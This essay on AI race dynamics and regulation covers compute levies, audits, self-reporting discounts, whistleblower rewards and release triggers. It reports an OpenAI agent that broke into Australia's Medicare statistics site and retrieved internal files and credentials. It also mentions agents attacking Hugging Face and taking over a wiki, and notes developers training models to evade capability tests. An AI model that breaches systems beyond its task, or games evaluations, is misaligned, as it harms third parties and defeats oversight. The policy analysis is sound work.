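In one of their examples, better technology raises a company's profits by 30% per unit of time if its market share stays the same. When the two companies are level, pulling ahead adds another 50% by taking customers from the rival. The hazard starts at 20% per unit of time and keeps growing. If the companies weren't competing for market share, both would stop when the hazard reached 30%, after about 1.0 unit of time. Because they are competing, they may continue until it reaches 80%, after about 3.5 units.

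Competition makes the companies go too far, but there is a limit if each can see immediately when the other stops. They never go past the point where each would rather stop as long as the other does too, because a company that stops there knows its rival will notice and follow.

Slow detection can remove this safeguard. Until the rival notices that a company has stopped, it keeps taking that company's customers, and the danger keeps rising. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. With faster detection, both companies eventually stop, but each prefers to wait until it has proof that the other has stopped.

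Trust also matters when each company thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. If they trust each other very little, they always race until disaster. At moderate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race forever. Faster detection can initially make things worse at these moderate levels, because it makes waiting for the other company to stop more attractive.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model companies that can pause and start again. A safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety work can handle, rises at speed $g$, which is slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced company is above the threshold. The companies can race at top speed or pace themselves by staying level with the threshold.

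Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits and $\beta$ the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If both companies slow their rate of progress from 1 to $g$, each loses profit growth of $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If only one slows down, it loses $(1-g)\alpha$, because its rival's progress still lowers its profits at the full rate. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, these losses are 0.5 and 1. The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with the two losses.

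- If the hazard is below 0.5, the companies race.
- If it is between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is above 1, they can pace themselves, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

The model expresses a hazard that varies with capability as the constant hazard that would make racing equally attractive. In one example, this equivalent hazard is 0.9, which is in the middle range, and one company has a small lead. If its rival will always race, the leader gets 0.3448 per unit of initial profit by racing and 0.3396 by waiting for the rival to catch up. The leader therefore races, even though both companies would do better if they both paced themselves. In this range, a government might help just by giving each company good reason to expect the other to hold back.

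Faster safety research also helps, because the companies then give up less growth by pacing. If $g$ rises to 0.9, the two cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the companies can sustain restraint at much lower levels of danger.

Hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a company can build a lead inside its own laboratory before its rival responds. In the model, a new system becomes public only after a fixed lag. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold, the longest lag that sustains pacing is about seven times longer at a hazard of 0.9 than at 0.6. Requiring companies to disclose internal models would shorten the lag, and would be most useful when the hazard is only moderately high. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, no amount of disclosure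 makes the companies pace themselves.

Neither model shows which range real developers are in, because nobody has measured the hazard or how quickly safety improves. Both models also include only two companies, and with more companies, each would have more rivals to watch.

### Rules for the companies that build on a model

Developers also respond to rules for the companies that build products on their models. Besides giving the three-field example described earlier, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* proves that some weak minimum standard for these downstream companies will lower safety whenever the developer and the downstream company share revenue and each one's safety costs rise with the square of the amount of safety it adds.

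Suppose a developer and a downstream company split revenue equally, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without any rule, each adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5 and each makes a profit of 0.1875. Now the regulator requires the downstream company to reach a final level of at least 0.49. If the developer adds nothing, the downstream company has to add all 0.49. It receives 0.245 and spends 0.240, so it barely stays in business. The developer receives 0.245 and spends nothing, which is more profit than the 0.1875 it made without the rule. It therefore prefers to add nothing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

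Any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect in the example. A standard of 0.38 lowers safety by almost a quarter.

A stronger pair of rules can make everyone better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the downstream company must bring the product up to 1, safety doubles and each side's profit rises to 0.25. An informal agreement can't achieve this, because once the developer has reached 0.5, the downstream company would add only 0.25.

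*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no such backfiring. In its model, competing downstream companies bear the costs of accidents, so they want a certain level of safety even without a rule, and a standard below that level changes nothing. They also negotiate the developer's fee after the developer has invested in safety, so a developer that invests less gets a lower fee. In the backfiring model, the two sides agree how to split the revenue before the developer invests. That difference in timing probably matters, though Tsoy attributes the contrasting results to the other model's simple cost formula and its less direct treatment of competition and bargaining.

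| Measure | Effect on safety investment | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for downstream companies | Rises if the standard exceeds what they would choose | They may stop using AI if it is too strict |
| Audited minimum for the developer | Rises only if it exceeds what downstream companies want | The developer may leave the market if it is too strict |
| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits, so adoption may slow |
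| Subsidy for downstream companies | Rises if they already invest | Public cost |
| Subsidy for the developer | Rises if downstream companies invest nothing | Public cost |

The audit has a limited effect because downstream companies do less safety training when the developer does more. Suppose they want 100 units of safety training in total and the developer supplies the equivalent of 60, so they add 40. If an audit makes the developer supply 80, they add only 20 and the total doesn't change. The audit improves safety only if it pushes the developer above 100. A smaller increase can still save money, because the developer's work serves every downstream company. Tsoy finds that developers may invest too little because they don't receive the full value of this work.

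Tsoy limits his model to smaller errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and assumes the regulator enforces its rules perfectly. The downstream companies in his model want safety because accidents cost them money. They would have much less reason to prevent a harm that falls mainly on people outside the company, so his reassuring result about weak standards shouldn't guide rules on catastrophic risk.

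### All companies, the leader or none

If competition makes developers go too fast, a regulator should usually act on all of them. In the contest with a prize of 90, a levy of 100% on all three developers cuts total spending from 60 to 30. The same levy on only one makes it drop out, but the other two raise their spending from 20 to 22.5 each, so the total falls only to 45. The untaxed developers' expected profits rise from 10 to 22.5, which would give them a strong reason to lobby for a levy on their rival.

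When one developer holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up. In Gan's model, a small amount of restraint by one of three developers makes the others slow down if the prize is more than three times the value each company keeps without winning, and speed up if the prize is smaller. A regulator is unlikely to know which case applies, which is another reason to prefer a rule that covers all developers.

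Such a rule is also easier to defend if a government makes it. Companies that agree on a pace among themselves may break competition law. US guidance weighs the benefits of some joint research and standards against the harm to competition, but an agreement to slow down could still lead to lawsuits. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

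Helping the leading developer can be better than restraining it. Jensen and colleagues simulate two developers, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and halve the compute price for one or both. When capability makes safety moderately harder to achieve, it is safest to subsidise only the more productive developer, because its lead grows and it faces less pressure to neglect safety. When capability makes safety much harder to achieve, it is safest to subsidise neither. When capability has little effect on how hard safety is to achieve, and either company could cause a disaster, helping the weaker developer is safer than helping the leader.

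In this model, a large enough subsidy for one developer can make disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. This assumes that the subsidized developer has no reason to hurry once it has no serious rivals. The subsidy would also create a near-monopoly, with the high prices that follow. If the subsidy is too small, it can make disaster more likely.

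Subsidising the most careful developer isn't reliably safer either. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the subsidy helps when the careful developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, but it often does harm when their views are closer. If the careful developer would lose more in a disaster than its rival, subsidising the rival is often safer. The rival gains a lead and no longer needs to compromise as much on safety, while the careful developer keeps up most of its safety work. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by testing many combinations of numbers but did not prove them in general. Their model also doesn't include companies entering or leaving the race.

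Doing nothing is sometimes better than using the only measure available. A compute levy increases the danger if the weaker models that result do not make up for the lost safety work. A weak standard for downstream companies can also increase the danger.

The case for letting companies set the pace is narrower, because it requires a hazard high enough to deter them, rivals who can quickly see what each other is doing, and enough trust that each expects the other to stop. Even then, companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models count only their own lost profits, so they could accept a level of danger that is much too high for everyone else.

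## Getting truthful information through reports, audits and self-reporting

A levy or limit that covers every developer still depends on facts that the developers supply. A menu of options has the same weakness, because a developer can pick the option with more safety work and then not do it. Developers racing each other can also hide how capable their internal models are. A regulator can check only some of these facts against other companies' records.

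| What the developer reports | Outside record | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought | Chip makers' sales, customs records | Chips that a foreign affiliate bought |
| Electricity used | Utility meters | Power generated on site, and what the chips were doing |
| Cloud computing | Cloud providers' bills | Whether a job was training, research or customer use |
| Sales | Customers' invoices, VAT returns | AI bundled with other products |
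| Abilities of internal models | None | Everything, unless an evaluator tests the models |
| Effort spent on safety | None | Everything, unless an auditor sees the company's own files |

Outside records make lying much harder. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that people misreport about 1% of wages, which employers also report and withhold tax from, and 55% of income that nobody else reports. Those figures are for individuals, but a developer that wanted to understate its use of cloud computing would have a similar problem, because its provider would have to tell the same lie. Google is harder to check because it runs its own cloud and designs its own chips, so the government would have to ask Google's chip manufacturers and electricity suppliers.

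### When honesty is cheaper

Suppose a developer owes a levy of $T$ and considers reporting nothing. (The figures in this section's worked examples are illustrative.) If the tax office finds out, it collects the levy plus a penalty of $2T$. Honesty costs $T$, and evasion costs $3T$ with probability $q$, so honesty is at least as cheap if

$$3qT \geq T, \quad \text{or} \quad q \geq \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

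With a penalty of $k$ times the levy, the necessary probability is $1/(1+k)$, whatever the size of the levy. It is 50% for a penalty equal to the levy and 10% for a penalty of nine times the levy.

The chance of detection matters more than the chance of an audit, and it is lower. If auditors find hidden compute only half the time, the office has to audit two-thirds of developers to achieve a one-third chance of detection. But an audit can cover several past years. If each developer has a 13% chance of an audit every year and audits go back three years, any given year's report has a 34% chance of being audited.

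The rule also assumes that whoever decides to lie will bear the penalty. A manager who expects to collect a bonus and leave before the auditors arrive may lie even when the risk is a bad one for the company.

### Ceilings on fines

The EU's AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion therefore risks €600 million. If it can gain €150 million by hiding something, the fine deters it only if

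$$q \times 600 \geq 150, \quad \text{or} \quad q \geq 25\%.$$

If the company also has to give up the gain, 20% is enough. If it keeps a gain of more than €600 million, the fine can't deter it.

American penalty caps are much lower. California's frontier AI law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even if detection were certain, it would take 50 separate penalties of $3 million to offset a developer's gain of $150 million. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day for leaving false information in a disclosure statement comes to $365,000 a year.

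A regulator whose fines are capped at a low level needs another threat. The European Commission can require a provider to withdraw a model from the market. If the company above makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, losing those sales for two months would cost it about €670 million in revenue, more than the largest possible fine. But the company knows that the Commission may hesitate to cut off thousands of European businesses over a false report.

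### Choosing whom to audit

Robert Townsend showed in 1979 how to use fewer checks when verifying claims is expensive. Suppose a developer's profit is equally likely to be 30, 80 or 130, and the government wants to raise 40 on average. With a 50% tax, it has to audit any developer that reports 30 or 80, because one that earned 130 could otherwise report either and pay less tax. No developer gains by reporting 130, so that report needs no audit. The government could instead charge a flat 45 and audit only a developer that says it can't pay, taking whatever profit the audit finds. This also raises 40 on average, with half as many audits.

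Townsend's scheme resembles a loan more than a tax, and few governments would take a struggling company's entire profit. But its logic also applies to regulators, who need to check the claims that save a developer money. Under a safety rule, a developer usually saves money by claiming that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Evaluators should therefore examine a developer that reports no such ability at least as thoroughly as one that reports having found it.

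Winston Harrington's 1988 model shows how regulators can use past behaviour to guide audits when fines are low. Suppose obeying a rule costs a developer 10 a year and the largest possible fine is 5. A developer that considers only one year is better off breaking the rule, however often it is audited. Now suppose the regulator keeps a watch list. Each year, it audits developers off the list with a 20% chance and adds any violators it finds. It audits those on the list with an 80% chance and removes any it finds obeying.

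A developer off the list breaks the rule and expects to pay a fine of 1. One that obeys while on the list pays 10. Being on the list therefore costs 9 more for a year, and nothing after that, because in either position the developer has a 20% chance of being on the list the next year. If money a year from now is worth 90% as much as money today, getting off the list is worth 8.1. By obeying, a listed developer avoids the fine and gets off the list whenever auditors come, which is worth

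$$0.8 \times (5 + 8.1) \approx 10.5.$$

That is more than the 10 it costs to obey, so listed developers obey even though the fine alone would not be enough to make them. But only a fifth of developers are on the list at any time, and the rest break the rule. Harrington's approach suits late paperwork or small errors in a token count, but not a rule that a developer must never break.

Some field evidence also favours targeting. In Gujarat, India, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator to more than double the likelihood of inspection for a random group of factories. Inspectors cited more violations, but average pollution did not fall significantly. The extra inspections found no additional extreme polluters, the factories on which the regulator concentrated its costly penalties.

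### A discount for owning up

In 1994 Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed how a regulator could save on investigations by fining companies less if they report their own violations. Suppose the fine for a violation is $100 million and the regulator detects 20% of violations. Hiding a violation then costs a developer $20 million on average, so if the fine for self-reported violations is $19 million, the developer does better by reporting.

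Deterrence hardly changes, because a developer considering a violation now expects to pay $19 million instead of $20 million. If the industry commits ten violations a year, the regulator previously had to catch two and collected $200 million. Now developers report all ten and pay $190 million in total, and the regulator can spend its time repairing the damage.

The regulator must still be able to catch developers that don't report their violations. If it dismisses its investigators because everyone is reporting, and the detection rate falls to 5%, hiding a violation will cost only $5 million on average and developers will stop reporting. The discount for self-reporting should also end once an investigation or a news story has begun. Otherwise a developer can wait to see whether anyone notices a violation before reporting it.

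### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI had asked the model how much the government spends per head on skin medicines in different parts of the state of Victoria. When the model struggled to find the figures, it got into the non-public part of the site, ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

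Almost 100 pages of government emails and texts, released on 23 November, show what happened next. This table follows Information Age's account, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, with dates in Australian time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare statistics site |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can send security tips |
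| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency in charge, see the email almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the site offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

The warning therefore took 83 days. The more common figure of 84, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, comes from counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for the first 54 days, but knew about it for at least the last 29. A self-reporting rule has to deal with these two delays differently.

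**Not looking.** OpenAI found the breach only because it began to review old training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Kaplow and Shavell's discount gives a developer no reason to start such a review. Suppose searching its logs would cost $2 million, there is a 10% chance that they contain a breach, and the search would find any breach. Without a search, the developer expects to pay 10% × 20% × $100 million = $2 million. Searching would raise its expected costs to $3.9 million, made up of $2 million for the search and $1.9 million in reduced fines.

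The regulator could waive the fine for reported breaches, but the developer would still barely break even on the search and would have less reason to prevent breaches. A better option is to double the fine for breaches the developer never looked for. Not searching would then cost $4 million on average, slightly more than searching. The regulator could also require monitoring directly, since an auditor can more easily check that a monitoring system is running than find a hidden breach. Reviews on this scale are feasible. OpenAI's covered billions of agent runs, according to Information Age. Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

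**Reporting late.** OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the same inquiry that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He said the company had learnt that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By then OpenAI was monitoring training in real time and had just alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours.

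Early reports contain mistakes, and a regulator has to tolerate them. In its September email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its public statement later that month listed credentials among what the model retrieved from the same agency. If a regulator punishes an honest error in a first notice as severely as a cover-up, companies will wait to report until they are certain. The regulator could instead set the lowest fine for developers that give notice within two days and correct it later, and raise the fine with each day of delay.

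Most deadlines for reporting a breach run from the day the company discovers it, which rewards slow discovery. Counting from the day of the breach would instead punish companies for not reporting breaches that nobody could have detected. A reasonable compromise is to count from the day a competent monitoring system would have detected the breach, although lawyers would dispute that date.

**Fear of liability** can keep a developer from reporting a breach. Suppose that anyone who learns of the breach can sue, and that lawsuits and lost contracts would cost the developer $50 million. Hiding the breach now costs 20% × $150 million = $30 million on average. Reporting it costs $50 million plus the reduced fine, so even waiving the fine wouldn't persuade the developer to report. No public evidence shows that this fear delayed OpenAI, but it could easily affect the next company. After OpenAI came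 forward, Australia's government asked for urgent advice on whether the company had committed any offences.

In American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could remove part of the $50 million by stopping prosecutors and plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence. Victims could still sue for compensation using other evidence.

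### What happened when the US cut fines for polluters

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered discounts like these since the 1990s. Its Audit Policy reduces fines for companies that find a violation voluntarily, disclose it promptly, correct it and prevent it from recurring. A normal fine combines the money the company saved by breaking the law with a sum based on the gravity of the violation. The agency waives all of the gravity-based sum if the company found the violation through a systematic audit. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) explains that the reduction is only 75% if the company found the violation some other way, and that repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm don't qualify.

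The agency can still collect what the company saved, which makes reporting unattractive when the violation saved a lot of money. Suppose a factory saved $4 million by not installing a filter, and the gravity part of the fine, which reporting would waive, is $1 million. Reporting costs the factory $4 million, while hiding the violation costs $5 million multiplied by the chance of detection. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if that chance is above 80%. If the violation were a late form that saved $10,000, and the gravity part were $90,000, reporting would be cheaper at any chance above 10%.

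Companies seem to have responded in this way. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* compares the violations that companies disclosed with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and disclosures more often involved reporting failures and less often involved emissions. AI regulators who charge confessing developers the full savings from a violation should expect many reports about late documents and few about expensive shortcuts in testing.

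Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined whether companies that report their own violations behave better afterwards. On average, after facilities committed to police themselves, they had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinized them less. These effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but Toffel and Short found no evidence of them among facilities with a history of problems.

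A regulator should therefore not relax its inspections just because a developer has reported its own violations. The study is also weaker evidence than an experiment, because companies chose whether to join, and those that joined may have planned to improve anyway. In related work, the same two researchers found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations after a recent inspection or other enforcement action. OpenAI's decision to search its logs after the attack on Hugging Face became public fits this pattern.

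### Duties to report AI incidents

Several laws now require frontier developers to report some incidents.

| Place | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice, depending on the harm | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
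| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. California's definition covers loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make catastrophe materially more likely. It probably doesn't cover an agent that breaks into a statistics site while looking for the price of skin medicine. Australia has no dedicated AI safety law yet, but its government wants to introduce one in 2027. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations.

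OpenAI has meanwhile written its own reporting rules. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published six days after the company emailed Services Australia, describes six other incidents. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those where it may have to notify an outsider, have no fixed deadline, so the people who most urgently need a warning have no guaranteed date for one.

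A company that writes its own definitions can also decide that an incident doesn't count. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring but didn't disclose it, and later said it wasn't a security incident. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

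Governments also need to get better at handling the reports they receive. Services Australia checked its inbox once a day and first rated the breach as low in impact, and its security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A single government office staffed around the clock would be a better recipient than a public mailbox. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that existing regulators could often act on such reports without new AI-specific powers.

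### Paying employees to speak up

Employees can tell the regulator what their company conceals. Suppose 50 people at a developer know about a false report, and each has a 1% chance of telling the regulator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. That is above the one-third in the audit rule, and it requires no audits. If only ten people know, the chance falls below 10%, so a developer filing a false report would tell as few people as possible.

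Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied what makes people come forward. They randomly selected 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, spanning 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and recorded 58 facts about each. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, and 27% a financial one. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and 13% received death threats. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported it outside.

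Beri and Baker recommend giving whistleblowers protection from retaliation, anonymous channels and rewards similar to those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays 10–30% of the resulting penalty. Their cases provide little evidence about rewards, because only four of the 30 people used a formal process that could have paid them. The evidence for rewards comes mainly from other researchers' experiments and from the SEC's programme, which led to more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023.

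A larger problem, which Beri and Baker acknowledge, is that the sample contains only famous whistleblowers whose reports succeeded, so it can't show what separates them from colleagues who stayed silent. Only 13% of the sample wanted anonymity, but the share among all whistleblowers is probably higher, because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous.

A low ceiling on fines also limits whistleblower rewards that are set as a share of the fine. Under the EU's ceiling, a 10–30% share of the largest fine on a company with €20 billion of turnover would be €60–180 million. Under California's ceiling, it would be $100,000–300,000, and many researchers at frontier developers would not give up their careers for that. California's law protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. A state that wants to pay more could use money from its levy, as long as the reward stays below the fine.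 Otherwise an employee and the company could arrange a violation and share the amount by which the reward exceeds the fine.

Rewards also attract many useless tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 people. An AI office would have fewer companies to watch, but it would need staff who can tell a real violation from a disagreement about how to test a model.

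### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

An outside reviewer can check things that invoices don't show. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how a reviewer could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the document in which it promises to test for and limit severe risks. In the least demanding version, one of the big four accounting firms reads organisation charts and public documents. In the most demanding version, accountants and technical experts interview staff and inspect code and monitoring systems every year, and the developer delays certain decisions until it complies in key areas. A regulator would learn very little from the least demanding version about what an internal model can do.

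Even a thorough compliance review shows only whether a developer follows its framework. A developer can follow a weak framework perfectly, so the regulator needs a separate review of whether the framework is good enough.

Reviewers also create security risks, because they may see security systems or the files that contain a model. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone from Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access customer data at the bank Capital One. Supervised reading rooms and logs of every file a reviewer opens reduce these risks, but they make the review slower and more expensive.

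Homewood and colleagues focus on reviews that companies commission voluntarily. Regulators have weak grounds for relying on these reviews, because a reviewer who reports bad news may lose the client. The best evidence of this problem again comes from the study by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan in Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution.

The four economists studied 473 factories for two years and changed the audit rules for a randomly chosen 233 of them. The regulator randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures were accurate.

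Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when about 59% actually did. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, which suggests they had been relying on false reports.

The experiment changed how auditors were selected, paid and supervised all at once, so it can't show which change had the largest effect. A frontier AI regulator could adopt all three by charging developers for reviews through its oversight levy, assigning reviewers itself and having a second team repeat a sample of the tests. Repeat testing is harder for AI than for chimney emissions, because two evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model could help with a cyberattack. The regulator can reduce this problem by requiring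 developers to keep a copy of each model they submit, so that both teams at least test the same model.

Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified reviewers, and few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. If only three can do the work and each also earns money advising developers, choosing among them at random won't make them independent. The regulator would have to bar reviewers from taking other work from the companies they assess, and pay the reviewers enough to replace the lost income.

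## Writing conditions for training and release

If a reviewer finds that a model can help with cyberattacks, the finding changes nothing unless a rule attaches a consequence to it. A complete rule has six parts: a trigger, the duty it imposes, evidence of whether the trigger has occurred, a decision-maker, a deadline, and a way for the developer to be released from the duty once the reason for it has gone.

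This table shows where the six parts appear in the EU's AI Act and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| Part | EU duties for models with "systemic risk" | Illinois annual audit |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or a decision by the European Commission | A model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
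| Evidence | The developer's count of its compute | The developer's compute records and accounts |
| Duty | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Hire an independent auditor |
| Decision-maker | The Commission | The auditor, on compliance only |
| Deadline | Notify the Commission within two weeks | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later |
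| Exit | Convince the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk | Revenue of $500 million or less in the previous year |

Neither rule requires a regulator's approval before a model is released, nor do the laws of California and New York. In all three states, the developer decides whether to release a model and only has to publish a report on it by the day of release.

A rule that requires approval needs a default in case the decision-maker misses its deadline. An understaffed office will let dangerous models through if a missed deadline counts as approval, and will hold up harmless ones if it counts as refusal.

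A condition can also start too late. A rule that applied only at release would have missed the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics site, because the agent was still in training or evaluation. A rule on training needs a trigger that a developer can recognise in advance. The EU's two weeks start when a model passes the threshold or when the developer learns that it will, whichever comes first. The New York State Senate text covers a developer that has started training a model and intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold.

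### Where four laws draw the line

| Place | Training compute | Revenue test for the heavier duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | August 2025 |
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

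**Compute** is the only one of these measures that a developer knows before training begins. The state laws count compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes, so a developer gains little by calling the second half of a run a new project. They don't mention the compute used to generate training data with another model. A fixed number of operations also becomes a less accurate measure of danger as training methods improve.

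The first version of New York's law also required compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Falling prices would have weakened that test, because a run that cost $120 million would drop below the threshold once compute prices fell by a fifth. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the law into line with California's.

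**Revenue** is easy to audit but a weak indicator of danger. A well-funded laboratory that builds a dangerous model and sells nothing is not a "large" developer in any of the three states. New York still requires it to report critical incidents, but penalizes only large developers for failing to report. The measure also lags, because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that grew from $400 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027 would not face the heavier duties until 2028.

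**Capability tests** measure the danger most directly, but the states require each large developer to set its own thresholds for the abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Illinois's definition of that risk is virtually identical to those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. A model that helped thousands of people commit small, separate frauds would probably not qualify, however large the total loss.

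New York can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. A developer that sets itself a strict threshold therefore takes on a legal risk that a rival with a vaguer threshold avoids. A common minimum threshold would remove the rival's advantage, but the regulator would need enough expertise to set one.

**Incidents** can trigger a duty without a forecast, but mostly only after someone has been hurt. In New York and Illinois, the theft of a frontier model's parameters counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. The main exception, in those states and in California, is when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Illinois and New York both give developers 72 hours to report, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

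The EU's incident trigger has a different gap. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems but not for the models inside them. This leaves it unclear when a developer must report misbehavior by an internal model that no product uses yet.

### Setting a threshold from the cost of mistakes

Any trigger makes two kinds of mistake. A false alarm imposes the duty on a harmless model, and a miss lets a dangerous one avoid it. Let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm, $M$ the cost of a miss, and $p$ the probability that a model is dangerous. Imposing the duty costs $(1-p)F$ on average in mistakes, and not imposing it costs $pM$. The regulator should therefore impose the duty if

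$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

Suppose a false alarm costs $20 million and a miss costs $180 million, net of what the duty would have cost. (The figures in this section's worked examples are illustrative.) The cutoff is a 10% chance of danger. This table applies this cutoff to 100 models that have taken a test of dangerous abilities.

| Test score | Harmless models | Dangerous models | Share dangerous | Cost of mistakes if the duty starts here |
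|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 59 | 1 | 1.7% | $1,680m |
| 25–50 | 17 | 3 | 15% | $680m |
| 50–75 | 6 | 4 | 40% | $880m |
| 75–100 | 2 | 8 | 80% | $1,480m |

The duty should start at a score of 25, even though most of the models it would cover are harmless. If failing to cover a harmful model did ten times as much damage, the cutoff would fall to a 1.1% probability of harm, and the duty should cover every model. The test would still be useful for research, but not for deciding who has to comply.

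Developers can also make a trigger useless by learning to evade it. If they trained six of the other dangerous models to score below 25, 7 of the 66 models in the lowest band (almost 11%) would be dangerous, so the regulator should again cover everyone.

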